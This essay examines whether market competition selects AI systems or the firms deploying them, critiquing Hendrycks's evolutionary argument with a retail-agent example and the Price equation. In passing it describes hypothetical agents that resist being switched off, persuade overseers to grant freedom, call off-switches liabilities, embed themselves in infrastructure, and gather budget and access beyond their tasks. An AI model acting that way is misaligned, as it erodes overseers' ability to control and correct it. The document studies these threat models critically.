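# Does Competition Select AI Systems, or the People and Firms That Deploy Them?

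## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence start from the fact that companies copy the models that serve them well and retire the rest, so the mix of systems in use changes over time. This is selection in the general sense, in which some variants become more common because people or circumstances keep or copy them more than others. Several writers infer that competition among companies and among states will fill the world with AI systems that seek power. But companies usually do the keeping and copying, and they receive the revenue, so it is unclear whether competition selects AI systems, the people and firms that deploy them, or both.

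### Two retailers and their purchasing agents

In a hypothetical case, two retail firms, A and B, sell similar goods in the same towns. Each leaves the buying of stock to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents compare suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders. The retailers are called deployers because they put the agents to work and decide whether to keep them. The company that trained the underlying models is called the developer.

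The agents come in two kinds. A "grasping" agent gathers more than its current job needs. It asks for a bigger budget than its orders require, requests sales data from departments it does not serve, and prefers contracts that route later decisions through itself. A "modest" agent works with the budget and access it has, and asks for more only when an order cannot otherwise go through. Each firm runs some of both and, after a while, keeps the kind that raised revenue more.

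Suppose the grasping agents do better at both firms, and a year later nearly all the purchasing agents are grasping. Competition seems to have selected the grasping agents, since there are now more of them, but it may also have selected firm A. If firm A switched to grasping agents early and took customers from firm B, the agents may have spread partly because firm A grew.

Who gained is a separate question. The retailers received the extra revenue, and the developer collected its fees. The grasping agents may direct larger budgets than before, but they own none of the money.

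### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument for expecting competition to produce power-seeking AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its premises are that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

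To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, Hendrycks borrows a test from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential success: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

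While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that they don't specify how traits are inherited, which could be through culture as well as genes, or why one type outdoes another. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, even though neither takes anything from the other.

Hendrycks then checks whether AI meets these conditions. AI systems will probably vary, because capabilities have been arriving gradually and in many systems, and because corporations, armies and private users will each adapt agents to their own needs. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, holds whenever someone copies a model, modifies it, or trains a new one to imitate it. It holds even for models trained from scratch, since developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked before. On differential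 success, Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as how much it propagates, and argues that accurate or efficient systems will propagate more.

The test is easy enough that web browsers pass it. Hendrycks uses them as an illustration. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft rebuilt its own browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

Competition among corporations and militaries creates the selection pressure. In the scenario Hendrycks describes, firms first use AI for tasks like writing emails and check the results carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They start giving AI agents open-ended instructions, and then bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose to their competitors. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay by Hendrycks for a general audience,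 extends this argument from companies to nations.

What would spread under this pressure, on Hendrycks's account, is selfishness in a behavioural sense: conduct that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not anything intends it. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this way. It is a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. For AI, Hendrycks gives examples such as these:

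- An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and never needs to do worse.
- An agent that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.
- An agent with more influence and resources will accomplish more, and people will adopt it more widely.

The behavioural definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish, even without any intent. By that standard, both grasping and modest purchasing agents qualify if they replaced human buyers. So a proof that competition favours "selfish" AI would not show that it favours grasping agents over modest ones.

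Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the known routes to it would lead AI systems to cooperate with humans. He sets out the reasons in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Reciprocity requires a partner with something to offer, and an advanced AI system would gain little from trading favours with humans. Kin selection favours relatives, and AI systems have little information in common with people. Selection between groups could favour AI agents that help one another but exclude humans. Hendrycks argues that the degree of danger depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects plenty of both.

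The evidence that competition has already changed AI for the worse comes from the history of AI methods. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ran on explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems such as AlphaZero learned from experience, which made them stronger and more general but much harder to understand, and developers adopted the new methods anyway. This supports the claim that competition can lead developers to give up a property people value. It has little bearing on whether competition favors systems that seek power, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more power-seeking.

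### From adopting agents to agents gaining power

Partway through Hendrycks's argument, the winners change from companies and countries to AI agents. Hendrycks first describes a pressure to delegate, under which companies and countries that resist fall behind and those that go along with it "will expand their influence". In the next paragraph, the winners are AI agents, which use their intelligence to gain power and influence for their own goals. Shortly afterwards, Hendrycks combines the two claims: "Corporations and governments will adopt the most effective possible AI agents", and those agents will tend to be power-seeking.

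The passage on power-seeking as a trait that improves fitness makes the same inference more briefly. An agent with more resources serves its creator's goals better, which helps it to propagate. In the retail case, a power-seeking agent with a large budget buys better stock, the firm earns more, and the firm installs more copies of the agent. The agent is then more common and the firm is richer, but whether the agent is more powerful depends on who decides how to spend the budget and whether the firm can take it back. The browser example has the same gap, because Chrome spread but the commercial gain went to Google.

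Hendrycks does describe two ways that wide adoption could give AI agents power. The first is delegation, because a firm that gives an agent a bank account and authority over staff has given it real power. The second is manipulation. Power-seeking agents might persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, and self-preserving agents might persuade owners that an off-switch is a liability, or become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that nobody dares remove them. But these are claims about what happens after firms adopt the agents, and they do not follow from Lewontin's conditions. Even the slides include the caveat that an individual agent "will not necessarily shore up power".

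The argument is still in dispute. *Evolutionary Pressures*, in Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, keeps "selfish" AI as the default expectation. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) renews an objection that likens AI under human control to domesticated animals. It also reports that the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues have joined the debate with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

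### Replicators, interactors and beneficiaries

Biologists had a similar confusion, arguing for decades over what "the unit of selection" is, until some philosophers concluded that the phrase covered several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains the difference between them with a herd of deer. Faster deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which tend to be fast as well, so the average speed of the herd rises.

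When wolves chase deer, the outcome determines which genes the next generation carries. The genes that make a deer fast are replicators, the things that get copied. The philosopher David Hull defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". The deer is the interactor, the thing that deals as a whole with its environment and whose success or failure there determines which replicators get copied. Hull introduced the word "interactor" in 1980 because Richard Dawkins, who had coined "replicator", was using that term for both the thing copied and the thing that interacts with the environment.

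The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd added the question of who benefits. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Lloyd 2008) distinguishes the party that benefits in the long run from the party that ends up with the adaptation. For Dawkins, the surviving genes are the long-run beneficiaries, although the deer has the fast legs. Lloyd insists that calling something an interactor does not imply that it benefits. She says the most common error in the biological debate is to find selection acting on an entity and conclude that the entity must have adaptations of its own.

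The entity that benefits can be different from the one that interacts with the environment. Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection* gives the example of the honeybee's sting, which kills the bee but protects the colony. It also reports a dissent from Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, who holds that the phrase "units of selection" is not ambiguous and that the units are simply the members of whatever population is evolving. Someone who takes that view still has to say whether the evolving population in the retail case is the agents or the firms.

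The vocabulary needs two adjustments to fit a market. The first is a broader view of how a replicator is connected to the thing that meets the environment. In deer, an embryo's growth connects genes to bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication* argues that the general idea of selection doesn't require this, and that other causal chains could make the connection. A manager's decision to renew a software contract could be one. The second is a wider sense of "beneficiary" than in biology, covering anyone who gains from the outcome of selection, including parties such as shareholders who are neither replicators nor interactors.

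The retail case has several candidates for each role. The replicator might be the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or the written instructions a retailer gives its agent. The interactor might be the agent, which has to satisfy the firm, or the firm, which has to satisfy its customers. The beneficiary might be the firm's owners, the developer or conceivably the agent.

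### Three claims about AI systems and resources

The statement that competition will produce power-seeking AI runs together three claims:

- Selection acts on AI systems. Some kinds become more common because deployers keep or copy them more than others.
- AI systems gain resources. They come to direct more money, computing power, access or influence than they did before.
- AI systems are disposed to seek resources. They have an acquisitive disposition, a stable tendency to gain such things beyond what the task requires.

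Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose suppliers grow tired of the acquisitive agents' contracts and offer better prices to the modest ones. Both retailers see the difference in revenue and drop the acquisitive kind. Selection has acted on the agents, yet no acquisitive agent is left, and the agents as a group direct less money than before because the oversized budgets have gone back to the finance department. One type can outgrow another without taking anything from it, which is also why Lewontin's bacteria can be under selection in unlimited broth.

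Suppose instead that both retailers have always used modest agents. Firm A is short of staff, so it gives its agents control of its whole buying budget and its warehouses. AI systems now direct far more money than before, but no kind of agent has displaced another, and none of them requested the extra authority.

An agent can have a disposition without gaining anything from it. Suppose grasping agents keep asking for larger budgets and the finance department always refuses. They bring in the same revenue as the other agents, so the firms keep the same mix of the two. The grasping agents are still acquisitive, and may have been since the developer trained them, before any retailer had to choose between agents.

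Some of the literature already treats disposition as a separate topic. *The Selfish Machine*, a critical reply to Hendrycks, sets aside an older argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AI systems will have a strong drive toward self-preservation unless someone builds them not to. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a population of AI systems or on competition. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a similar division in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They discuss evolutionary pressure as part of the race between companies and militaries, and put power-seeking under "rogue AIs" because gaining power can be a rational means to an AI system's other goals.

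Confusion is most likely when competition selects for an acquisitive disposition but the agents that have it gain no resources. Suppose the grasping agents bargain harder with suppliers and raise revenue at both retailers, so both keep them, but each retailer caps what an agent may spend and transfers the savings to its own account. Competition has then made the acquisitive disposition common, but the retailers hold the resources. An observer who counted agents would report a rise in power-seeking AI, although the accounts would show that the gains went to the two retailers as better margins.

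The claims also need different evidence. Records of which systems firms kept, and why, are evidence about selection, while budgets and permissions are evidence about resources. Establishing a disposition requires observing how an agent behaves when extra resources would not help with its task, since asking for money the task requires does not show a disposition to acquire resources. Hendrycks's conclusion requires all three claims to be true and to support one another. Competition has to favour acquisitive agents, their acquisitiveness has to bring them resources, and those resources have to lead to further copying.

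### The questions in order

Whether that loop closes depends on several questions, and the later ones are hard to answer before the earlier ones.

1. When a firm chooses between AI systems, what exactly does it copy, keep and discard?
2. How much of the change in the mix of AI systems comes from some firms outgrowing others, and how much from the choices made inside each firm?
3. Who ends up with the resources, and with the control over them?
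4. Under what conditions does choosing AI systems for profit favour an acquisitive disposition, and when does it favour modest agents?
5. What have experiments with competing AI agents found so far?
6. Who controls the copying, and what changes if humans lose that control?
7. Given the answers, is "AI power-seeking" an accurate description, or does the power-seeking belong to the deployers?

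## Identifying what is copied, kept and discarded

Retailer A could drop its grasping purchasing agents by cancelling its licence for the underlying model, by keeping the model but rewriting its instructions, or by leaving both unchanged and taking away the agents' authority to sign contracts. Each choice discards something different, and the grasping behaviour may survive some of them.

In an appendix, Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet Lewontin's conditions, including musical genres, legal systems and car designs. "AI agents" is a single entry on the list, but an agent has several layers that people can copy or replace separately, and selection can act on one layer without acting on the others.

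To find the population under selection, start by listing everything that a developer or deployer could keep or discard by itself. Then pick a trait, such as grasping, and turn Lewontin's three conditions into questions about each item on the list:

1. Does it vary in the trait?
2. Do new ones inherit the trait?
3. Does the trait affect how often people keep or copy the thing?

The last question is whether the trait helps cause its own spread. Hendrycks, following Godfrey-Smith, requires that the trait correlate with how much information an individual leaves behind, partly because the trait affects that amount. Suppose grasping agents happen to run on a cheaper model and retailers choose that model for its price. Grasping agents would spread, but the selection would be for low price, since grasping did not cause the spread.

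Keeping a system also differs from copying it. A retailer that runs one agent for five years has kept it without copying it, until it installs the agent in forty more shops. Hendrycks counts both, arguing that evolution needs only a resemblance between one version and the next. Some biologists require more than resemblance, which matters most for proposals to treat people and AI as a single unit.

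### Patterns inside a network, and Drexler's claim

During training, a developer runs a neural network on example tasks, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts all the weights slightly. This procedure is called gradient descent. Over many steps, it strengthens patterns that improve the training score, while others fade. A pattern here means a regular way of getting from an input to an output, such as requesting extra money whenever a form has a space for it.

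The behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting AI motivations, treats patterns as the objects of selection because they differ from one another, carry over from one step to the next, and affect the score. An agent could therefore become grasping before any retailer has a chance to choose it.

Still, there is only one network here, and the algorithm calculates each adjustment instead of trying random variants and discarding the failures. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, bases a general argument on differences like these in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects). He claims that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

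The argument starts with organisms, which pass on nothing if they die before reproducing. Every feature of an animal exists because it helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, or because it was a genetic by-product of a feature that did. Those ancestors had to stay alive to pass on anything, so all other features depend on self-preservation.

AI development has no such precondition. Gradient descent keeps the parameters that reduce error on the training tasks, while researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. Even a network that is still useless partway through training provides information about which way to move the weights. The training objective does not include the system's own persistence. Drexler concludes that drives to survive and to acquire resources do not emerge by default.

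The words "by default" matter because Drexler accepts that an AI system can acquire goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour in other ways, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), imitation of the people in its training text, or profit maximisation by combined AI and corporate entities. Such behaviour would come from particular conditions that developers could change, and would not underlie everything else the system does.

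### Whole models in deployment

Drexler's claim is harder to defend for deployment. A retailer that cancels a licence stops using all of the model's weights at once, including those that worked well, so it is choosing among whole systems. Later in the same essay, Drexler agrees that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and compares this to breeding domestic animals. Whole systems therefore do face selection, though Drexler can still claim that it favours usefulness rather than survival.

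But a trait can help a system last even if nobody counts it as useful, as with Hendrycks's agent that is awkward to switch off. Internet Explorer had this kind of advantage for a while because some websites required it and users could not remove it. Hendrycks expects AI systems that plead not to be switched off, or that imitate a dead relative, to have a similar advantage because some people will be reluctant to part with them.

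In the retail case, a grasping agent that routes every contract through itself is expensive to replace, so a manager might renew it even if a modest agent would bring in slightly more revenue. This can happen without anyone including persistence in a training objective, just as selection on genes produces animals that avoid being eaten even though genes have no objective.

Drexler is therefore right about training but leaves out part of what happens afterwards. How much this matters depends on how much information deployment decisions carry. A decision to renew or cancel gives a single yes or no on a model with billions of weights, whereas training adjusts those weights a very large number of times. A few rounds of renewals can change which existing models are common, but they are unlikely to produce a complex new disposition unless developers feed the results back into training. Neither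 Drexler's argument nor Hendrycks's set of examples shows how often firms keep a model because it is hard to remove.

Model weights, taken as a population, pass the test provided there is a source of variation. Copying is practically exact, so inheritance is strong, and deployers clearly adopt some models more than others. But *The Selfish Machine* points out that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Complex cells, for instance, make at most about one mutation for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. The paper objects that Hendrycks never settles whether the equivalent variation in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers.

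In practice, copying a file of weights adds almost no variation. The differences come from developers who train separate models, and from developers or deployers who fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new examples. Ten thousand copies of one unmodified model are therefore not a varied population. Most computer viruses are also copied with almost no variation, so *The Selfish Machine* classes them as marginal cases of natural selection.

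Model lineages are less clear-cut. A developer's new model usually inherits something from the one before, and developers are more likely to continue a line that sells. But the leading developers have only a few lineages, each new model may include large designed changes, and developers borrow from one another. When one AI team publishes a better architecture, its competitors can adopt it immediately. Drexler contrasts this with biology, where bats could never acquire the wings that birds evolved.

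*The Selfish Machine* argues that as developers share more innovations, lineages become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Suppose a developer publishes a training method that makes purchasing agents better negotiators but, as a side effect, also makes them greedy. If every other developer adopts the method, all the lineages become greedy without any displacing another. Selection would still occur, but it would act on the training method.

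### System prompts and agent software

A system prompt is text that a deployer places before every task to tell the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Agent software is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Of all the candidates, these two meet the test most easily, because both are easy to change and to copy exactly, and a firm can compare two versions within days.

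Developers already run repeated rounds of variation and selection on system prompts, on the prompts that users write, and on full models. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, describes a survey of these methods by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists and AI researcher behind the recent paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Pilgrim and colleagues have also let prompts evolve in an experiment.

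The Darwin Gödel Machine, an example Boudry takes from the same survey, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Agents that score well become the parents of further versions. Because the agents are themselves code, an agent that is better at coding may also be better at producing its successors. Boudry stresses that people chose the tests, so they still decide what counts as success.

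Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that different selectors can act on the same system at different stages. The developer may favour obedient systems, and a platform that builds on the developer's model may then favour whatever holds users' attention. In the retail case, "selected by competition" is therefore incomplete until someone names the selector. The developer may have chosen the model because it follows instructions well, while the retailer chose the prompt because it raised revenue.

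A retailer can, however, copy a prompt perfectly and still get different behaviour, because the prompt's effect depends on the model. "Secure the best terms you can" might produce polite bargaining from one model and demands for control of the warehouse from another. The prompt is a replicator in either case, but grasping behaviour is an inherited trait of the prompt only while the model stays roughly the same.

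### Firms and their routines

Armen Alchian applied evolutionary ideas to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms cannot know in advance which action will earn the most, but that they survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whether the profit came from foresight or luck. An economist can therefore predict which kinds of firm will become common without assuming that any owner calculated correctly.

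Alchian's account left open what lasts from one year to the next. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter answered that it is a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things such as setting prices, ordering stock, hiring staff and deciding what to research. In their theory, routines play the part that genes play in biology. A profitable firm invests and expands, so its routines govern a larger share of the industry. An unprofitable firm shrinks or goes bankrupt, and its routines may disappear with it. When results are poor, firms also search for new routines, which adds variation.

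Firm A's routine might be to let purchasing agents sign any contract below a certain sum without a manager's approval. The routine continues when managers leave, and it affects profit. If it makes firm A grow, more of the town's buying will follow the routine. In the terms of the deer example, the routine is the replicator and the firm is the interactor, with the firm's growth taking the place of reproduction. *The Selfish Machine* treats growth without distinct acts of reproduction as another marginal case of natural selection, and gives empires as an example.

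The main problem with treating firms as the units of selection is that they imitate each other. If firm B notices that firm A's agents buy well and copies the routine, the routine has spread even though firm A has not grown. The two firms are also now more alike, so less of any later difference in their growth can come from that routine. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. This analogy works for studying how practices spread, but it works badly for tracing which firms' descendants fill the market, because a copied practice no longer belongs to one firm's line.

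Nelson and Winter explained why imitation doesn't erase all differences between firms. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a working template. A rival sees only part of the original and has to guess the rest, and much of the skill may exist only in the habits of the staff, so good routines spread slowly to other firms.

AI agents probably make routines spread to other firms faster. A buying routine that once depended on the judgement of twelve experienced buyers may now consist largely of a prompt, some code and a list of permissions. Anyone who obtains the files can reproduce it, and a software vendor can sell the same package to both retailers. Competition would then spread a routine mainly through purchases and copying, and less through the growth of the firm that first used it.

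### People and AI as a single unit

In a 2025 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could together become one evolutionary individual, a whole on which selection acts as it acts on an organism. The complex cells that make up animals and plants came from an earlier merger of this kind, between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that had once lived separately.

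*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of an article in which Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread across human institutions, which advises people, mediates between them and learns from their responses. Competition might favour this system for how well it coordinates people, even though it does not reproduce. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the early signs the two biologists cite: AI already influences whom people date and what jobs they get, people's behaviour trains the systems that later influence them, and many people are coming to rely on AI for memory and decisions. The institute describes the idea as speculative.

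Dependence alone would not make humans and AI one individual, because they would also have to reproduce together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way this could happen. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device, and require parents to have the contents of their devices copied to their children's. A child would then inherit both the parents' genes and an AI system shaped by the parents' use of it. Selection could act on these human-AI pairs because they would vary, resemble the parents' pairs, and differ in how many descendants they left.

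The law matters because it holds the partners together before they have any tendency to stay together. Rainey's laboratory demonstrated this principle with bacteria, mixing red and green strains of one species in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to an even mix, this selection rule kept both strains present. In theoretical models, the partners can then evolve interactions that keep the mix stable after the rule is removed.

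Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, refines the proposal by separating three routes:

- AI systems persist and change without reproducing. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the human–AI pair has no offspring. Current large language models broadly fit this description.
- AI systems reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with humans, as separate species sometimes do.
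- Parents pass AI systems to their children, so that the AI becomes part of what a child inherits. The device law is an example of this.

This narrows the 2025 claim considerably. The worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg described persists without reproducing, and Rainey now places such systems largely outside full evolutionary individuality. They can change which humans do well, but selection has no lineage of human–AI pairs to act on. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Rainey writes that persistence can make a system dominant, but "only reproduction allows cumulative evolution" of traits that belong to the combination. A borderline case would arise if institutions allowed people to have children only while using a particular AI system. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) adds that Rainey's paper sets out conditions for such a transition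 and does not predict one.

Businesses may reach those conditions sooner than families. Rainey observes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in AI systems, someone could copy those systems to a new site, recruit new staff and start a firm that closely resembled its parent. Market competition would then act on combinations of business and AI, and the people in them might keep their jobs only as long as they followed the AI's routines. Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, arguing that most organisations don't replicate at present because training people and transferring a structure costs too much, and that AI agents could lower that cost. This is a short theoretical abstract with preliminary results, so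 it supports little beyond the claim that the mechanism is plausible.

A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that the real unit of selection might be a person plus an AI system, in which case bad intentions and market pressure would be part of the process from the start. Boudry replied that "humans + tools are nothing new". He said that societies have been selecting against fraudsters and predators for thousands of years, and that each powerful tool has led to an arms race between abuse and defence, as with locks and lockpicks. His reply also applies to Rainey and Hochberg, though he was not addressing them.

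Rainey had already considered a version of this objection, with hammers as the example. People and hammers also shape each other over time, and a good hammer can affect how well its owner does. But Rainey argues that an AI system learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can become dependent on each other much faster.

That answers the objection that AI is no more than an ordinary tool, but it does not establish linked reproduction. A hammer may even meet that criterion better, because it stays the same hammer when a parent hands it to a child, whereas a company can replace the model behind a family's chatbot subscription at any time, for every customer at once. Boudry's reply therefore holds for most present uses of AI. It would not hold for a firm that produced copies of itself, including its staff structure, because those copies would carry the plan of a whole business,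 which a hammer does not.

### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the three questions to each candidate as things stand now.

| Candidate | Does it vary? | Do new ones inherit its traits? | Do its traits affect keeping or copying? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns inside a network during training | Yes, within one network | Yes, from one training step to the next | Yes, through the training score | Selection in a loose sense, without a population of separate copies |
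| Model weights | Between different models and fine-tuned versions, but not between copies of one model | Yes, almost perfectly | Yes, when deployers adopt or retire models | A population, if deployers have different models to choose from |
| Model lineages | Yes, but there are few of them | Partly, with much borrowing from rivals | Yes, since developers tend to continue lines that sell | A weak case, because descent is tangled |
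| System prompts and agent software | Yes, and changes are cheap | Yes, while the underlying model stays similar | Yes, when firms compare results | The clearest case |
| Firms and their routines | Yes | Routines persist within firms, and rivals also imitate them | Yes, through profit, growth and bankruptcy | Firms are interactors and routines are replicators |
| Combinations of people and AI | Yes | Rarely, because the partners seldom reproduce together | Possibly | Not yet a unit in the strict sense |

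More than one row can apply to the same event. When firm A installs a successful purchasing agent in forty new shops, it makes more use of a set of weights, copies a prompt and extends a routine. Finding out which of these carried the grasping behaviour requires comparing cases that share some of them but not others.

### When many firms license one model

Licensing changes the answer because it removes variation from one layer and leaves it in the others. Suppose firms A and B license the same purchasing model from the same developer. Firm A grows and firm B shrinks. Firm A now runs more copies and firm B fewer, but all the copies have the same weights, so the mix of models across the two firms hasn't changed. Hendrycks cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Because the weights don't vary between these two firms,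 competition between the firms cannot select some weights over others.

Competition can still select among the things that differ between firms running the same model. Retailer A might tell its agents to secure as much budget as possible, while retailer B tells its agents to stay within their orders. If retailer A wins customers because of its instruction, and other retailers copy it, competition has favoured a budget-seeking prompt. Someone who watched only the agents' conduct might report that budget-seeking models were spreading, although every retailer was still running the same model.

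Hendrycks describes two possible futures near opposite ends of this range. In the optimistic one, which he considers highly improbable, one trustworthy developer supplies nearly everyone, and its researchers' intentions shape most advanced AI. In the darker one, firms use different models and adapt their agents to their own tasks. A widely licensed model combines features of both, since its weights can be uniform while the prompts, tools and permissions vary greatly.

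Selection among models still happens, but in the market where developers compete to license them. A retailer's success affects that market only indirectly, through renewals. If a firm with a grasping prompt and a firm with a modest one both profit, both renew, and the developer has no commercial reason to prefer either kind of agent. If only the firms with grasping prompts survive to renew, the developer may start training its next model to suit them, and a trait that began in a prompt could end up in the model's weights.

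Updates complicate the record further. When the developer replaces the licensed model, the agents at both firms may change overnight, though neither retailer chose the new behaviour. The developer may have picked the new version because earlier customers preferred something like it, or for an unrelated reason such as lower running costs. Drexler also describes "fleet learning", in which many deployed copies share updates based on their combined experience. If the developer pools the retailers' data in this way, what firm A's agents learn about suppliers also improves firm B's agents, and firm A's advantage shrinks.

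Swapping prompts and models can help show which of the two makes agents grasping. An investigator first gives firm B's agents firm A's prompt, keeps the model the same, and checks whether they become grasping. The investigator then restores the original prompts and changes the model. If grasping moves with the prompt, the prompt is the thing to track. If it appears at both firms under either prompt and disappears when the model changes, it came with the licensed weights, and comparing the two firms' growth cannot show whether competition favours it.

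## Calculating how much selection acts between firms and within them

Suppose an investigator swaps prompts and models between retailers A and B and finds that the model determines whether a purchasing agent is grasping. This finding doesn't explain why grasping agents became more common. Suppose also that each retailer runs a mixture of two models, one that makes its agents grasping and one that makes them modest. Over a year, both retailers change the proportions, and retailer A also opens new shops and installs more agents.

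| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Grasping agents at the start | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Agents at the end | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Grasping agents at the end | 114 (76%) | 16 (16%) | 130 (52%) |

Each firm cut its grasping share by four percentage points, yet the share across both firms rose by two. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happened because firm A, where most agents were grasping, grew by half while firm B stayed the same size. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that retailers prefer grasping agents, even though both reduced the share they used.

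Total selection on AI systems combines selection between firms, where the mix of systems changes because some deployers grow faster than others, and selection within firms, where the mix changes because each deployer chooses which systems to keep. Biologists separate effects like these with an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970.

### The Price equation

The average value of a trait can change because individuals with more of the trait leave more successors than others, and because successors differ from the individuals they came from. Price's equation adds the two effects together. For an AI agent, the successors are all the copies of it in use at the end of the period, including the original if the firm kept it.

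The philosophers Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, write the equation in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × δ) / w̄

- z is the trait of one agent, here 1 if it is grasping and 0 if it is modest. The average, z̄, is then the grasping share, and Δz̄ is the change in that share.
- w is the number of successors an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
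- δ is the difference between the successors' average trait and the agent's own. It is zero if the copies are faithful.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. To calculate it, multiply each agent's distance above or below the average in w by its distance above or below the average in z, then average the products. The covariance is positive if grasping agents tend to leave more successors.
- E means the average over all agents.

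Within firm A, the 80 grasping agents left 114 successors, or 1.425 each, and the 20 modest agents left 36, or 1.8 each. The covariance between being grasping and number of successors is −0.06. Dividing it by the average of 1.5 successors gives −0.04, which is the four-point fall in the grasping agents' share. If the copies are faithful, the other term is zero.

The equation also works when the individuals are firms. In that two-level form, it reads:

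change in the average trait = (covariance of firm growth with firm average) / mean growth + (average of growth times within-firm change) / mean growth

In symbols, with capital letters for firms:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z) / W̄ + E(W × ΔZ) / W̄

Here Z is a firm's grasping share at the start, ΔZ is the change in that share, and W is the firm's growth, the number of agents it has at the end divided by the number at the start. The two retailers start with equal numbers of agents. If they did not, the larger firm would need more weight in the averages.

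The calculation for the retail case goes as follows:

1. Firm A's growth is 1.5 and firm B's is 1.0, so mean growth is 1.25.
2. Firm A is 0.25 above the mean in growth and 0.3 above it in grasping share, and firm B is below by the same amounts. Both products are 0.075, so the covariance is 0.075.
3. Dividing 0.075 by 1.25 gives 0.06. The between-firm term is +6 points.
4. Each firm's share fell by 0.04. Multiplying by growth gives −0.06 for firm A and −0.04 for firm B, which average −0.05.
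5. Dividing −0.05 by 1.25 gives −0.04. The within-firm term is −4 points.

The sum is +2 points, as in the table. Both firms selected against the grasping model, but firm A's growth more than made up for it.

This result is about agents, and counting firms would have given a different one. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group selection and related models, Martins and Nomura (2026) distinguish a change in how common a trait is among individuals in groups from a change in how common each kind of group is. The retail case had one mostly grasping firm and one mostly modest firm at both the start and the end of the year, so the mix of firms did not change.

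### Changing the numbers

Suppose both firms start with the same mix, 50 grasping agents out of 100, and each again cuts the grasping share by four points. Firm A ends with 69 grasping agents out of 150 and firm B with 46 out of 100. The overall share falls from 50% to 46%. The between-firm term is zero because both firms started at the average, so firm A's growth multiplied both models equally. The term is also zero for any trait of the weights when all firms license one model.

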